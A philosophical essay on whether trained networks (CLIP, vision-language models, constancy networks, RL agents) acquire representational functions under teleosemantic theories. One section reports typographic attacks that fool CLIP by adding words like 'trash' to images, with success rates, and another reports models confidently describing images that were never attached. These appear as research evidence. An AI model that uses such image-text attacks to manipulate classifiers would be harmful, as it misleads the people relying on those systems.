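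The other pairs in a batch determine what the encoders have to distinguish. Rough outlines are enough to separate a mug from a dog and a bike. If a second mug, captioned "grandmother's mug", replaced the bike, the image encoder would need to use finer details to tell the mugs apart. A batch of 32,768 pairs will usually contain many images this similar, so a network probably can't match images to captions well using crude cues alone.

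The trained model can sort images into categories it was never given as labels. It encodes the category names as text and picks the name whose encoding is closest to the image's. CLIP matched the accuracy of an earlier network, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet photo-sorting test this way, without using any of the test's 1.28 million training images. CLIP's activations therefore carry much information about what is in a picture, but on any teleosemantic theory, carrying that information is not enough to give them the function of detecting those things.

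### Connecting a vision encoder to a language model

Most systems that chat about pictures use the other design. Gemma 3, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes it, passes an image through a vision encoder called SigLIP, then pools and projects the result into 256 "visual tokens". These are vectors of the same kind that the language model receives for words, and they sit in its input next to the text. Training then uses the familiar loss with one addition:

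−log p(xₜ | image, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here the text might be a caption, or a question about the image followed by its answer.

In the second design, the vision encoder has usually already learned from image-text pairs, so this design tends to contain something like the first. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a choice between two versions of an encoder, one optimised for language and one for spatial detail. The language version was chosen because its features were already aligned with language, which made training converge better.

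Developers differ in which parts of a model they train. The *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a first stage that adjusts only the small adapter between the image encoder and the language model, and a second that also adjusts the encoder but not the language model. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL's training changes all three parts together from the second stage on, while the model learns to answer questions about images. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also describes further training of an encoder that starts from published weights. These choices affect what functions a part can have, because a part gains no new history of selection from training that does not change it.

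Some developers train on images and text together from the start, which *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) calls early fusion. In what it calls late fusion, images are added only after a period of training on text. The loss can be the same in both, but in late fusion the language model's states first form while only text affects the loss, and early fusion has no such period. This difference should matter in any theory that appeals to why a state is there. The mug test doesn't distinguish between the two, because swapping the mug for a photograph affects either loss only by changing what somebody wrote.

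### The argument that matching is not enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that CLIP has a suitable causal relation to the world, since people photographed real scenes and described them, but they doubt that it has the right history. The contrastive objective rewards only matching images with captions, so they see no other standard of success and no obvious pressure in favour of states that track the world beyond what matching requires. They grant CLIP limited sensorimotor grounding, their term for a connection between vectors for words and vectors for pictures, but doubt that its states refer to things in the world.

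They are equally skeptical that connecting a vision encoder to a language model helps give the system states that are about the world. If training on text has already given the language model such states, the combined system inherits them. They argue that the mapping from the encoder adds nothing, because the language model's weights are frozen in the typical systems they have in mind, such as Flamingo and LLaVA. In a later post they add that a model that receives images would represent only "patterns in pixel space" unless it had a suitable history of learning.

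The claim about connected encoders is persuasive if the language model is frozen. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports units inside such language models that respond to particular image content. Changing these units can remove a concept from the caption, so the rest of the network uses their response. But if training on text put the units there, their response to pictures doesn't help explain why they exist. Even when the language model is frozen, training changes the adapter and sometimes the encoder, and these might acquire functions of their own.

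The argument from freezing doesn't apply to models like Qwen2.5-VL, because training adjusts the language model's states according to how well they help it answer questions about images. Those states therefore have a history that involves images. (How far an older function survives such changes is a separate question.) Whether this history gives the states the function of detecting mugs depends on the same issue as it does for CLIP, because success in training still means matching a recorded answer.

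The claim about CLIP fits less well with Coelho Mollo and Millière's tentative argument that predicting text can sometimes select for states that track the world. There are far more ways to describe situations than there are situations, so a network can predict text more efficiently by representing the situation than by memorising descriptions. This reasoning seems to apply at least as well to CLIP. One mug can appear in countless photographs and captions, and a state that tracks mugs would be an efficient way to match them. So even if training selects only for what matching requires, that may include tracking mugs.

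They could reply that their best example from text is a model trained on transcripts of a board game, where fixed rules tie the moves to the state of the board, and that web captions are far less orderly. They could also say that the simplest common factor behind a set of photographs and captions may be something less definite than a mug. The second reply seems stronger, and whether it is right is partly an empirical question.

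### What the person writing the caption knew

As in the mug test, a caption can depend on facts that aren't visible in the image. Someone who has picked up a wax apple may caption its photo "wax apple", even though it looks exactly like a photo of a real apple. A photograph of a mug is paired with the word "mug" because the same mug was in front of both the camera and the writer.

The network can use what a caption writer knew only if that knowledge corresponds to something visible in the image. If wax has a slight sheen, a state that responds to the sheen lowers the loss, but only because caption writers could tell wax from fruit. CLIP may have learned to recognise places in the same way. OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons* reports that CLIP can often recognise that a photo was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even in which neighbourhood. This comes from the researchers' own snapshots, so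 it isn't strong evidence about accuracy. But people who caption their holiday photos generally know which city they were in, and it is hard to explain how CLIP learned to recognise San Francisco unless the photos' actual locations affected its training through what these people wrote.

The contrastive signal depends on more than pixels, but whether that produces a detection function depends on the theory. Papineau's and Shea's accounts both favour the caption as what the system has the function of detecting, because a match succeeds, and training reinforces it, whenever the recorded caption contains the word "apple".

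Neander's theory gives a different result because she looks for a state's content among its causes. The image encoder receives only the image, so the caption is not a cause of its activation. The candidates are the apple, the light and the pixel array, and her rule about information favours the apple. Image-text training is therefore one of the clearer cases in which theories that start from the input give more support for a function of detecting things in the world than theories that start from the consumer. That support is limited if writers give a painted apple the same caption as a real one.

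Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in a footnote that images might give a model more direct access to properties like shape than words do, because images are entirely iconic, meaning that they resemble what they show, while language is iconic only in places. But this concerns the relation between the input and the world, and does not show what training selected for. A picture of a mug also resembles other pictures of that mug at least as closely as it resembles the mug.

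There is some evidence that iconicity doesn't guarantee much even about the properties that images show most plainly. Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, tested ImageBind, a model that uses frozen CLIP encoders for images and text. They gave it sentences that imply a visual property without mentioning it. For example, an eagle in a nest has folded wings, and an eagle in the sky has outstretched ones. They checked whether each sentence's vector was closer to that of the matching picture than to that of the mismatching one. It was closer on average for shape (60 sets of sentences and pictures) and colour (12 sets), but there was no significant effect for orientation (24 sets) or apparent size. Two smaller CLIP models showed the effect only for shape.

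A pixel array displays orientation and apparent size as directly as shape, so if resemblance alone determined what a model picks up, it should have picked up all three equally well. One explanation for the difference is that captions seldom depend on orientation or apparent size. CLIP's training may even discourage attention to apparent size, since it uses random crops of each image, which can change how large an object looks while the caption stays the same. However, some of these samples are small, and the errors may come from the text encoder rather than the image encoder, because the text encoder may fail to extract from a sentence which way a baseball bat is pointing.

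### One unit for a photograph, a drawing and a name

In 2005, neuroscientists described a neuron in a human patient that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports similar units in CLIP's image encoder. One responds to photos of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of him, and to an image of the word "spider". A face-detecting unit in an older image classifier did not respond significantly to drawings or text. Goh and colleagues also examined a sample of 50 units from one late layer of CLIP and judged 76 per cent of them interpretable.

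This is close to what Dretske asked for in 1986. A photograph of a man in a costume and a picture of the letters s-p-i-d-e-r have almost nothing in common as pixel arrays, but they lead to the same internal state, so it is quite implausible that the unit represents one particular visual pattern. In Dretske's example, though, the rattlesnake was the only candidate left for what the internal state represented. Here the images share a subject that people talk about, but Spider-Man has never existed and so could not have caused any of them.

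Other units fit this description. A unit for the colour yellow also responds to the written words "banana" and "lemon". A Donald Trump unit also responds, though more weakly, to his political associates, such as Mike Pence. More than 90 per cent of the images that activate it most strongly relate to Trump, but these include caricatures and campaign slogans as well as photographs. Goh and colleagues compare the units to the topic features of word embeddings, and suggest the phrase "inverse grounding" for the way the vision side became more abstract through its connection to language.

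A topic is not a pattern of pixels, so this counts against the most proximal reading of CLIP's states, but it gives little support to the reading on which they detect objects. A good mug detector should respond to mugs but not to the word "mug" written on paper. A unit that helps match images with captions should respond to both, since either image might well have a caption about mugs.

The same sensitivity to writing causes striking mistakes. Goh and colleagues added words to photographs from ImageNet and checked whether a classifier built on CLIP's features changed its answer to the category they were aiming for. They tried each of the following on 1,000 images, changing roughly 7 to 8 per cent of the pixels:

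| Text added | Target category | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| "$$$" | piggy bank | 36.4% |

These words are not typical, because the researchers searched for ones that would work, partly by looking for units that were sensitive to text. But OpenAI notes that handwriting on a piece of paper is often enough to fool the model.

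Suppose somebody sticks a label saying "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classifies the apple as an iPod. This is a malfunction if the function of CLIP's states is to detect kinds of object, but it may not be if their function is to help match an image with its probable caption, because images containing the word "iPod" very often have captions about iPods. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) connects CLIP's tendency to rely on text in images to training captions that repeat that text. Training reinforced this tendency, so it is difficult to say that CLIP is failing at what training selected it to do.

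A mistake of this kind can't settle the issue alone. People also make errors when the word "green" appears in red ink (the Stroop effect), and nobody concludes that human vision represents words instead of colours. Labels are decent evidence about objects, and a person who trusts the label on a jar of salt is still trying to find salt. But if the jar holds sugar, they find out by tasting it. CLIP's training had no such correction, and if the caption repeated the label, matching the image to it lowered the loss whatever was in the jar.

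### Answering without the image

A language model with a vision encoder can also answer without using the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as which fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, and put them to leading models without attaching any image. Every model confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time, averaged over 20 subject areas. With extra instructions like those evaluators often add, most models did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

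They also ran four models on six standard benchmarks with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy. This figure can exaggerate how well they do without images, because it includes correct guesses. One benchmark has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 70 per cent with images and guessed at random without them would keep 71 per cent of its accuracy. But chance can't explain all of the results. On 2,000 medical questions with five options each, where random guessing would get 20 per cent right, GPT-5.1 got 44 per cent right without the images and 65.5 per cent with them.

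Later studies differ on how often models can answer correctly without the image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models did so on 2,190 of 4,751 questions, or 46 per cent. Pooling five models raises the figure, since each model is another chance to guess correctly. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports nearly the opposite result on questions designed to resist guessing. On its basic questions, six open-weight models scored 40 to 69 per cent with the image and 5 to 9 per cent without it.

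Scores can also stay the same for different reasons when images are removed. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that removing the images hardly changed the results on some tasks. On one of these, all three models scored zero with and without images, so the unchanged score reflects failure rather than good guessing. On a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, however, one model scored 100 per cent without images.

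None of this shows that models ignore the images they are given. As *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out, an answer alone doesn't show whether the model relied on the image. A doctor might guess a diagnosis correctly from a patient's history and still look at the X-ray. Asadi and colleagues say they are not claiming that models never use images, and some of their results suggest that models do. They removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. On the remaining questions in a general academic benchmark, the models still scored 67 to 73 per cent with images. On those in a microscopy benchmark, they scored 15 to 23 per cent, down from 61 to 69 per cent on the full benchmark and about what guessing among five options would produce.

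Tests that degrade the image also indicate that models use it. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the model LLaVA scored 94 per cent on 300 yes-or-no questions with intact images, and 78 per cent under the heavier of two levels of black masking. With no image, it answered "no" to every question and scored 50 per cent. Its answers therefore depend on what is in the image. But all of these tests change the pixels, so they can't show whether a model is sensitive to the pictured object or only to the picture.

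An experiment on training data by Asadi and colleagues is more informative about function. They trained a small language model with no vision encoder on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large set of chest X-ray questions, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading image-reading models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. The text of the questions evidently contains many clues to the answers, and a model trained on the same data with the X-rays included could use the same clues.

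How much the text reveals about the answer affects how strongly training favours states that respond to images. If the text already gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, using the image to raise it to 0.99 lowers the loss by only 0.10. If the text gives it a probability of 0.5, raising it to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.68. Asadi and colleagues hypothesise that training to predict the next token leads models to take the shortest route to the answer, but they have not traced the mechanism. If they are right, the fact that a state responds to fractures may do little to explain why training preserved it, whenever the wording of the question was informative enough.

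CLIP can't do well in training by ignoring the image, because its image encoder never receives the caption. If every image in a batch of 32,768 were blank, the loss could not fall below log 32,768, or about 10.4. Although there are doubts about what else matching images to captions selects for, it does select for responding to the image. Training a language model to answer questions about images guarantees this only when the answers can't be guessed from the questions alone.

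## Whether networks trained on images and video acquire perceptual constancies

Training CLIP to match images to captions makes its image encoder respond to the image, but when the image shows a mug, the encoder could be responding to patterns in the picture rather than to the mug. On Schulte's theory, the encoder's response represents the mug only if a constancy mechanism keeps that response stable while the image of the mug varies. Researchers can test a network for such a mechanism.

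### Compensating for the light or ignoring it

As with Balthazar's white and grey surfaces, a pale mug under a weak lamp can reflect as much light into the camera as a dark mug under a strong one. To detect how pale a surface is, a network has to respond differently to these two mugs, but in the same way to the pale mug under either lamp.

A network could respond to the pale mug in the same way under both lamps by ignoring brightness. Developers often train a network to give the same output for cropped and recoloured copies of an image. A network trained this way may respond identically to a red mug at noon and at dusk without compensating for the light, because it discards colour and would respond the same way to a blue mug.

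A network might also memorise how each surface looks under each lamp in its training set. It would then tell the mugs apart only under those lamps, whereas a network that compensates for lighting should also cope with new ones. A network that compensates can estimate a lamp's strength only from clues such as shadows and surrounding objects, so falsifying those clues should push its answers in a predictable direction.

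The same problem arises for size. An object's height in an image is roughly proportional to its real height divided by its distance, so a network needs some information about distance to recover the real height.

### Colour constancy in trained networks

Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, trained networks to classify the surface colour of an object floating in a computer-generated room. The object had one of 1,600 standard colours, called Munsell chips, and the room was lit by one of 279 natural illuminations. Of these, 202 were more than 10 units from standard daylight, on a scale where neighbouring chips are typically 7.3 units apart, so a network that ignored the lighting would often pick the wrong chip.

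As a control, the researchers trained networks of the same design on the same colours under a single fixed daylight. *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy* (Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that both kinds of network learned their own task. On new objects, the networks trained under varied light picked the exact chip 76 per cent of the time, and those trained under fixed light did so 86 per cent of the time. Under four lights that were not used to train either kind, the varied-light networks had a median accuracy of 80 per cent and the fixed-light networks 0 per cent.

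The two kinds of network had the same design and were trained on the same labels, and during training the states of both correlated well with surface colour. But nothing in the fixed-light training separated the colour of the surface from the colour of the light reaching the camera, so it is hard to see how that training could have given those states the function of detecting the surface. Balthazar worried about animals that can compensate for changes in light although their ancestors never encountered such changes. That worry doesn't apply to the fixed-light networks, because without varied lighting in training they didn't acquire the ability.

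The varied-light networks also failed as expected if they were compensating for the lighting. The back wall of the room had six coloured patches, and removing them cut median accuracy from 80 to 40 per cent. When the researchers put an object lit by one light into a room lit by another, median accuracy fell to 0, and the errors tended to grow with the difference between the two lights (correlation 0.59). A network that used only the object's pixels would have given the same answer in either room.

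### Whether networks just find the brightest region

Balthazar's main objection to Schulte was that a constancy mechanism might respond to a property of the incoming light that stays the same when the lamp changes, such as which region is brightest. Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026), in *Human-aligned evaluation of a pixel-wise DNN color constancy model*, tested this along with other cues. People wearing virtual-reality headsets memorised a grey lizard under neutral light, then picked it out from five lizards under coloured light. A network that estimates the surface colour at every pixel did an equivalent task on images of the same scenes.

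The researchers then made one cue at a time uninformative. For instance, they removed the brightest-region cue by adding a bright object whose colour in the image stayed neutral under any lighting. The table shows the resulting change in a constancy index, where 0 means no constancy and 100 means perfect constancy.

| Cue made uninformative | People, indoors | Network, indoors | People, outdoors | Network, outdoors |
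|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour just around the lizard | −23.8 | −17.0 | −14.4 | −16.1 |
| Brightest region | −8.0 | −0.1 | −1.4 | −11.3 |
| Average colour, by adding objects | −21.0 | −37.1 | −10.7 | −64.0 |
| Average colour, by recolouring the scene | −74.5 | −87.1 | −67.2 | −78.4 |

Losing the brightest-region cue barely affected the network indoors and had only a modest effect outdoors, so the network does not depend mainly on that cue. This does not refute Balthazar, since the images that lead the network to a particular answer still share some property. But that property must combine the lizard's surroundings, the average colour of the scene and probably much else. It is far less natural than being grey, and Schulte's theory selects the most natural of a state's normal causes.

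The network matches people less closely than it might appear from the table. Before the test, the researchers adjusted part of the network on unaltered images of the same two scenes. The network's large loss of constancy in the outdoor scene when objects were added may be partly an artefact, because the index becomes unstable when the network's estimates for the five lizards lie close together. Changing the colour just around the lizard reduced people's constancy mainly when that colour contrasted with the colour of the light, but this contrast made hardly any difference to the network.

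### A shortcut through rendering noise

Researchers have also measured lightness constancy, which concerns how pale a surface is and not its hue. Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, showed people two patches in one scene, one in shadow and one under a lamp, and asked them to adjust the lit patch until the two looked equally pale. If r₁ is the reflectance of the shaded patch and i₁ and iₘ are the light falling on the shaded and lit patches, the chosen reflectance rₘ follows

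rₘ = r₁ × (iₘ / i₁)^(τ − 1)

where τ is 1 for perfect constancy and 0 for none. Suppose the shaded patch reflects 0.4 of its light and the lit patch gets five times as much light. With τ = 1 the match is 0.4, and with τ = 0 it is 0.08, which just equalises the light reaching the eye. The network averaged 0.79, which gives a match of about 0.29. People averaged 0.32, which gives about 0.13.

This does not show that networks have better constancy than people in general. The scenes were artificial and had few of the cues people normally have, and the network had trained on similar scenes. *Color constancy in real-world settings* reports that people's colour constancy is nearly perfect when they do a natural task in a natural environment.

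The network and the people also relied on different cues. When contrast with the immediate surroundings became uninformative, people's average fell to 0.09, while the network's did not drop significantly. Erasing the shadows on the floor reduced the network's performance much more than people's.

The researchers then trained the same design on images from another rendering program, which leaves more speckle in dimly lit regions. The new networks averaged 0.97. They still scored 0.07 in a control condition that removed every ordinary cue to the lighting, a small score but significantly above zero. They had evidently learned to use the speckle as a sign of dim light. Such a network compensates for lighting only when the speckle is present, and ordinary photographs don't contain it.

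All of these networks learned their colour task from computer-generated scenes, so the surface colours they learned to recover were values in a program's description of a scene. Selected-effects functions depend on what happened in training, where states that tracked those values lowered the loss. The colours in the 2022 study came from measurements of real Munsell chips, but this connects the training only weakly to real surfaces. The clearest evidence that networks can acquire constancies therefore comes from networks whose training involved very little of the world. It shows that gradient descent can produce a constancy mechanism when the training signal rewards one, but not that training on ordinary photographs does so.

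### Depth and viewpoint

DINOv2 is an image model that learns from photographs without labels or captions. Researchers often test models like this with a probe, a small extra network trained to read some quantity, such as depth, from the frozen model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about depth.

*Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024) reports that DINOv2's activations encode the depth and orientation of visible surfaces, and that those of the image generator Stable Diffusion do so almost as well. The models did worse at giving consistent responses to the same point from different viewpoints. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) also found that DINOv2's responses change as the camera moves. The paper's adapted version of the model, built to handle several views together, kept errors low even at extreme angles.

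*How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) seems to find the reverse. DINOv2 and the video model V-JEPA were very good at matching points between views but did much worse when probed for the three-dimensional layout of a scene. The studies may not conflict, since they used different tests and compared DINOv2 with different models. Reading depth from one photograph is also easier than reconstructing a whole scene.

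The 2025 result is a reason not to treat consistency across views as proof of constancy. A model that responds to mug handles would match the handle in two photographs even if it had no information about the mug's size or shape in space. A successful probe shows that a model's activations carry information about depth, but the model might never use that information to compensate for distance. If so, the information would not help explain the model's success in training, and carrying it would not be a function of those activations.

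A more direct approach is to ask models questions whose answers require constancy. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 155 models that take images and text. Average accuracy was 72 per cent for shape, 59 per cent for colour and 58 per cent for size. Larger models tended to do better, and the best, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored above 90 per cent. Those two models are now old, so the averages are weak evidence about current systems.

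Sun and colleagues suspect that simple geometric shortcuts account for the higher shape scores. They also ask whether any of these models compensates for physical changes or has only learned correlations from very broad training data. Accuracy can't distinguish the two. A plate photographed from the side makes an ellipse in the image, and a model might call it round because it has compensated for the angle or because many texts describe plates as round. A further test could use an oval plate photographed from an angle that makes its image circular. A model that relied on what it had learned about plates would still call it round.

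### Objects behind screens

Occlusion is harder to handle than a change of lighting because no light from a hidden ball reaches the camera. Developmental psychologists use the violation-of-expectation method to study what infants expect of hidden objects. They show infants a possible event and an impossible one and check whether the infants look longer at the impossible one.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) applies this method to V-JEPA, which is trained on videos with parts missing. It learns to predict its own encoder's output for those parts rather than every pixel. The tests use pairs of videos that differ in only one event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both videos, but in the impossible one it never comes out. The model is correct if its predictions fit the impossible video worse than the possible one.

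The researchers did not train V-JEPA on any of the test material or adapt it to the task. They conclude that an understanding of intuitive physics can emerge from training on ordinary video. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) seems to cast doubt on this, judging by its title.

The pairing is a good control, because a model can't succeed merely by predicting one kind of scene less well. But a worse prediction when the ball fails to appear does not show that some state in the model tracked the ball while it was hidden. The model may have learned only that when a moving patch disappears at one edge of a screen, a similar patch usually appears at the other. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could look for an activation that persists while the ball is hidden, then change it and see whether the model's predictions change accordingly.

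Video has one advantage over captions in the mug test. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and, in one of two recordings, drops through a trapdoor that the camera can't see. The recordings are identical until the ball comes out in one and not in the other, so the same prediction gets a different loss in each. The hidden ball therefore affects the training signal whether or not anyone notices it or writes about it. But trapdoors are rare, and a model with no clue that one is there does best by predicting that the ball will come out.

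Millikan could say that the ball explains why such predictions usually succeed, so a state that guides them can represent the ball. On Shea's account, though, training still seems to directly stabilise the predictions' agreement with the rest of the video.

### The sensorigraph

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a thought experiment with a much richer kind of recording, a "sensorigraph", which captures everything people sense and how they move. A model learns to predict these recordings as a language model predicts text, and in training it succeeds whenever its prediction agrees with the recording. They hold that even this would not settle whether the model's states refer to things in the world. This fits their view that sensory input and a body are not enough without a suitable history.

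The model would probably meet Schulte's condition. If somebody walks one metre towards a mug and its image doubles in height, the mug must have been two metres away, and walking another half-metre will double the image again. The model could efficiently predict thousands of such sequences by using one state to track the mug's fixed size and another to track its changing distance. The recordings would also contain the varied distances and lighting that Balthazar wants in the history.

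Dretske's 1986 condition looks even easier to meet. The recordings would include the sight of the mug, the feel of its handle and the sound of it landing on the table. A single internal state that responded to all three would help the model predict what came next, and training could keep adding new triggers for that state. If the model were then frozen, it would again be unclear whether the list of triggers could still grow.

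Schulte and Dretske ask which inputs lead to a state, while Coelho Mollo and Millière also ask what counted as success when training shaped it. The model could therefore meet Schulte's and Dretske's conditions but not Coelho Mollo and Millière's. Its training rewards predicting a person's sensations even when they don't match the world. If a recorded person hallucinated a mug, for example, the model would lower its loss by predicting the sensations of a mug that was not there.

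That supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's caution, but hallucinations would be a tiny part of the data. Tracking real mugs would nearly always be the best way to predict what people saw and felt. Someone who thinks a frog's visual state can represent flies, even though the frog also snaps at pellets, needs a further reason to deny that the model's state could represent mugs. The reason is that the frog needs to eat the fly, while the model needs the mug only to predict the recording.

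### Whether constancy is enough for representation

Tyler Burge gives constancy a larger role than Schulte does. He holds that a sensory state is a perceptual representation if and only if a constancy mechanism produces it. In his view, such mechanisms separate how things are from how they affect the perceiver, so their results can be accurate or inaccurate. If he is right that constancy is sufficient, the networks that recover surface colour may already have perceptual representations, provided that they also have the relevant functions. (Burge thinks these are necessary, and he has evolved ones in mind.)

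Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, draw on the philosopher John Haugeland to argue that constancy is not sufficient for representation. They give shivering as an example of a mere sensory response, which on Burge's view represents nothing. Shivering has the function of indicating a drop in body temperature, and it can occur when there has been no drop. A constancy mechanism differs in that it indicates something further away, but they see no reason why distance should turn a response into a representation. Variation in the input doesn't seem to do so either. The retinal image of a cube changes as you walk around it, while that of a sphere does not, but it would be odd to conclude that we perceptually represent only the cube.

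This criticism is weaker against Schulte, because he uses constancy to explain why a perceptual state represents a distal object and not something nearer. But the sphere also raises a difficulty for him if he requires variation in every case. He could answer that a sphere's image still changes with distance and lighting.

Their other criticism starts from the fact that constancy is rarely complete. Even a healthy visual system often produces an estimate between an object's real size and the size of its image, and the mechanism can't correct this by itself. Adams and Maher hold that a system is answerable to a standard of accuracy in its own right only if it can change its behaviour when it falls short. Otherwise it is like a window that should be shut but that somebody else has to close. They require only that the system be capable of responding to error, not that it notice or correct every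 one.

Once its parameters are frozen, the lightness network, which averaged 0.79, will make the same mistake about the same image every time. During training, a separate program measured the network's errors and adjusted its parameters. On Adams and Maher's view, this seems to make the network much like the window.

Adams and Maher's own example of a more promising case makes this less certain. Some evidence suggests that adult vervet monkeys punish infants for false alarm calls and reward them for correct ones. If so, Adams and Maher suggest, the monkeys' visual experiences might be answerable to a standard of accuracy in the right way, even though other monkeys supply the correction. If a whole troop can count as the system, perhaps a network together with its training program can too. However, an adult monkey can look for the eagle itself, while a video model's training program can only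 check the rest of the recording.

A network that never acts also has few ways to detect its mistakes after training. A person who misjudges the distance of a mug finds out by reaching for it. A frozen video model might still revise its later predictions when new frames conflict with earlier predictions, which would be a limited response to error. The violation-of-expectation tests don't show whether V-JEPA does this, because they measure only how badly a prediction fits.

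Adams and Maher's requirement is stronger than anything in Schulte's or Neander's theory, and a teleosemanticist can reasonably reject it. On Schulte's and Neander's theories, a toad that keeps snapping at cardboard is making a mistake whether or not it can learn to stop. If one accepts the requirement, though, better constancy would not be enough to make a network's states representations, because the network would also have to belong to a system that could detect its own errors and respond to them.

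## Reinforcement learning agents rewarded by what happens in their environment

Unlike a frozen video model, an agent can reach for a mug. If it misses, it receives different images afterwards, and during training it also doesn't get the reward. So in reinforcement learning, what happens to the mug can affect how the network is adjusted. Whether this gives the network's states the function of detecting mugs depends on exactly what determined the reward and what else would have earned it.

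### One pass through the loop

Take an agent that has to fetch a mug from one of two cupboards in a simulated kitchen. Each step of an attempt goes as follows:

1. The kitchen is in some state sₜ, which includes where the mug is and which doors are open. The agent has no direct access to this state.
2. The agent receives an observation oₜ, such as a camera image. The observation depends on the state but usually leaves part of it open.
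3. The policy π takes the history hₜ (all the observations and actions so far) and gives a probability to each possible action. The program draws an action aₜ from those probabilities.
4. The action changes the kitchen to a new state sₜ₊₁, and the agent earns a reward rₜ, say 1 if the mug is now in the gripper and 0 otherwise.

After a batch of attempts, the training program adjusts the policy's parameters. One common family of methods, called policy gradient methods, moves them in the direction

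g = E[ Σₜ (Gₜ − b) ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Here Gₜ = rₜ + … + rₙ is the reward from step t to the end of the attempt, and b is a baseline, roughly what the agent usually gets. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction in which changing the parameters increases the probability of the chosen action fastest. The program makes each action more probable if more reward than usual followed it, and less probable if less did. Suppose the agent opens cupboards at random and succeeds half the time, so b is 0.5. The actions in a successful attempt get a weight of 0.5, and those in a failed attempt get −0.5.

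This formula does not include the state sₜ, so the mug can affect the parameters only by changing what the agent observes or what reward it gets. Caption training has no equivalent to the effect through reward, because there the mug has to affect the parameters through what somebody wrote.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains another method, Q-learning. A system called DQN used it to reach human-level scores on Atari video games, with the pixels on the screen as its observations and the game score as its reward. The system estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of

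R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a discount that makes later reward count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the system already values lifting a visible mug at 1 but values opening the cupboard at 0. When it next opens the cupboard and finds the mug, the expression comes to 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The estimate for opening the cupboard goes up, although opening it earned nothing.

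### When one observation fits several states

Suppose the agent sees somebody put the mug in the left cupboard and close the door. The image now looks the same as it would if the mug were in the right cupboard. A policy that uses only the current image will find the mug on the first try half the time, while one that keeps some trace of what happened can find it every time. If the agent gets only one try, the trace adds 0.5 to the average reward per attempt, and training will tend to strengthen the connections that maintain it.

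The ideal trace is what engineers call a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the history:

bₜ = p(sₜ | hₜ)

If people move the mug to the other cupboard one time in ten, the agent's belief should be 0.9 for the left cupboard and 0.1 for the right. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) treats a network's learned memory as an approximation of such a belief, limited by the network's capacity and data.

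Agents don't always need memory to cope with places that look identical. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives an example in which two such places require different actions on the way to a goal. An agent that always responds to the same observation with the same action never reaches the goal, but one that acts at random eventually does, even without memory. If delay isn't penalised, the reward doesn't favour a faster agent over the random one.

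In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that agents need memory to do well at certain bets. Each bet is on whether an event will follow if the agent carries out a given series of actions. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but the event has a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases has to bet the same way in both, so it wins half its bets on average. The best possible agent wins 90 per cent, so the first agent falls short of it by 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 44 per cent. An agent with a smaller shortfall on such pairs must have a memory that distinguishes the two histories at least some of the time.

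This supports the idea that reward can select for states that track hidden things, but only where the tasks depend on differences in those things. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. His bets are also about future observations, and different hidden worlds can produce the same observations in every test up to a given length. An agent could therefore win every bet by predicting what it will see, without tracking which hidden world it is in.

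While the door is shut, the current image is the same wherever the mug is, so it is no longer a candidate for what the trace of the mug represents. The trace correlates with an earlier image of somebody putting the mug away. But in a varied training history the agent might also have found the other cupboard empty, or seen the mug through a gap in the door, and each of these could lead to the same trace and the same action. This is quite close to what Dretske wanted in 1986, except that the different routes are spread over time instead of over different senses. Balthazar's objection still applies, because one can list all the histories that lead to the trace and say that it represents whatever is on the list. But the list is much more disjunctive than "mug on the left", so Schulte's appeal to naturalness is strongest here.

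Such an agent also does better than the video model by Adams and Maher's standard. If it opens the cupboard on the left and finds nothing, its memory can change and it can try the one on the right, even with its parameters frozen.

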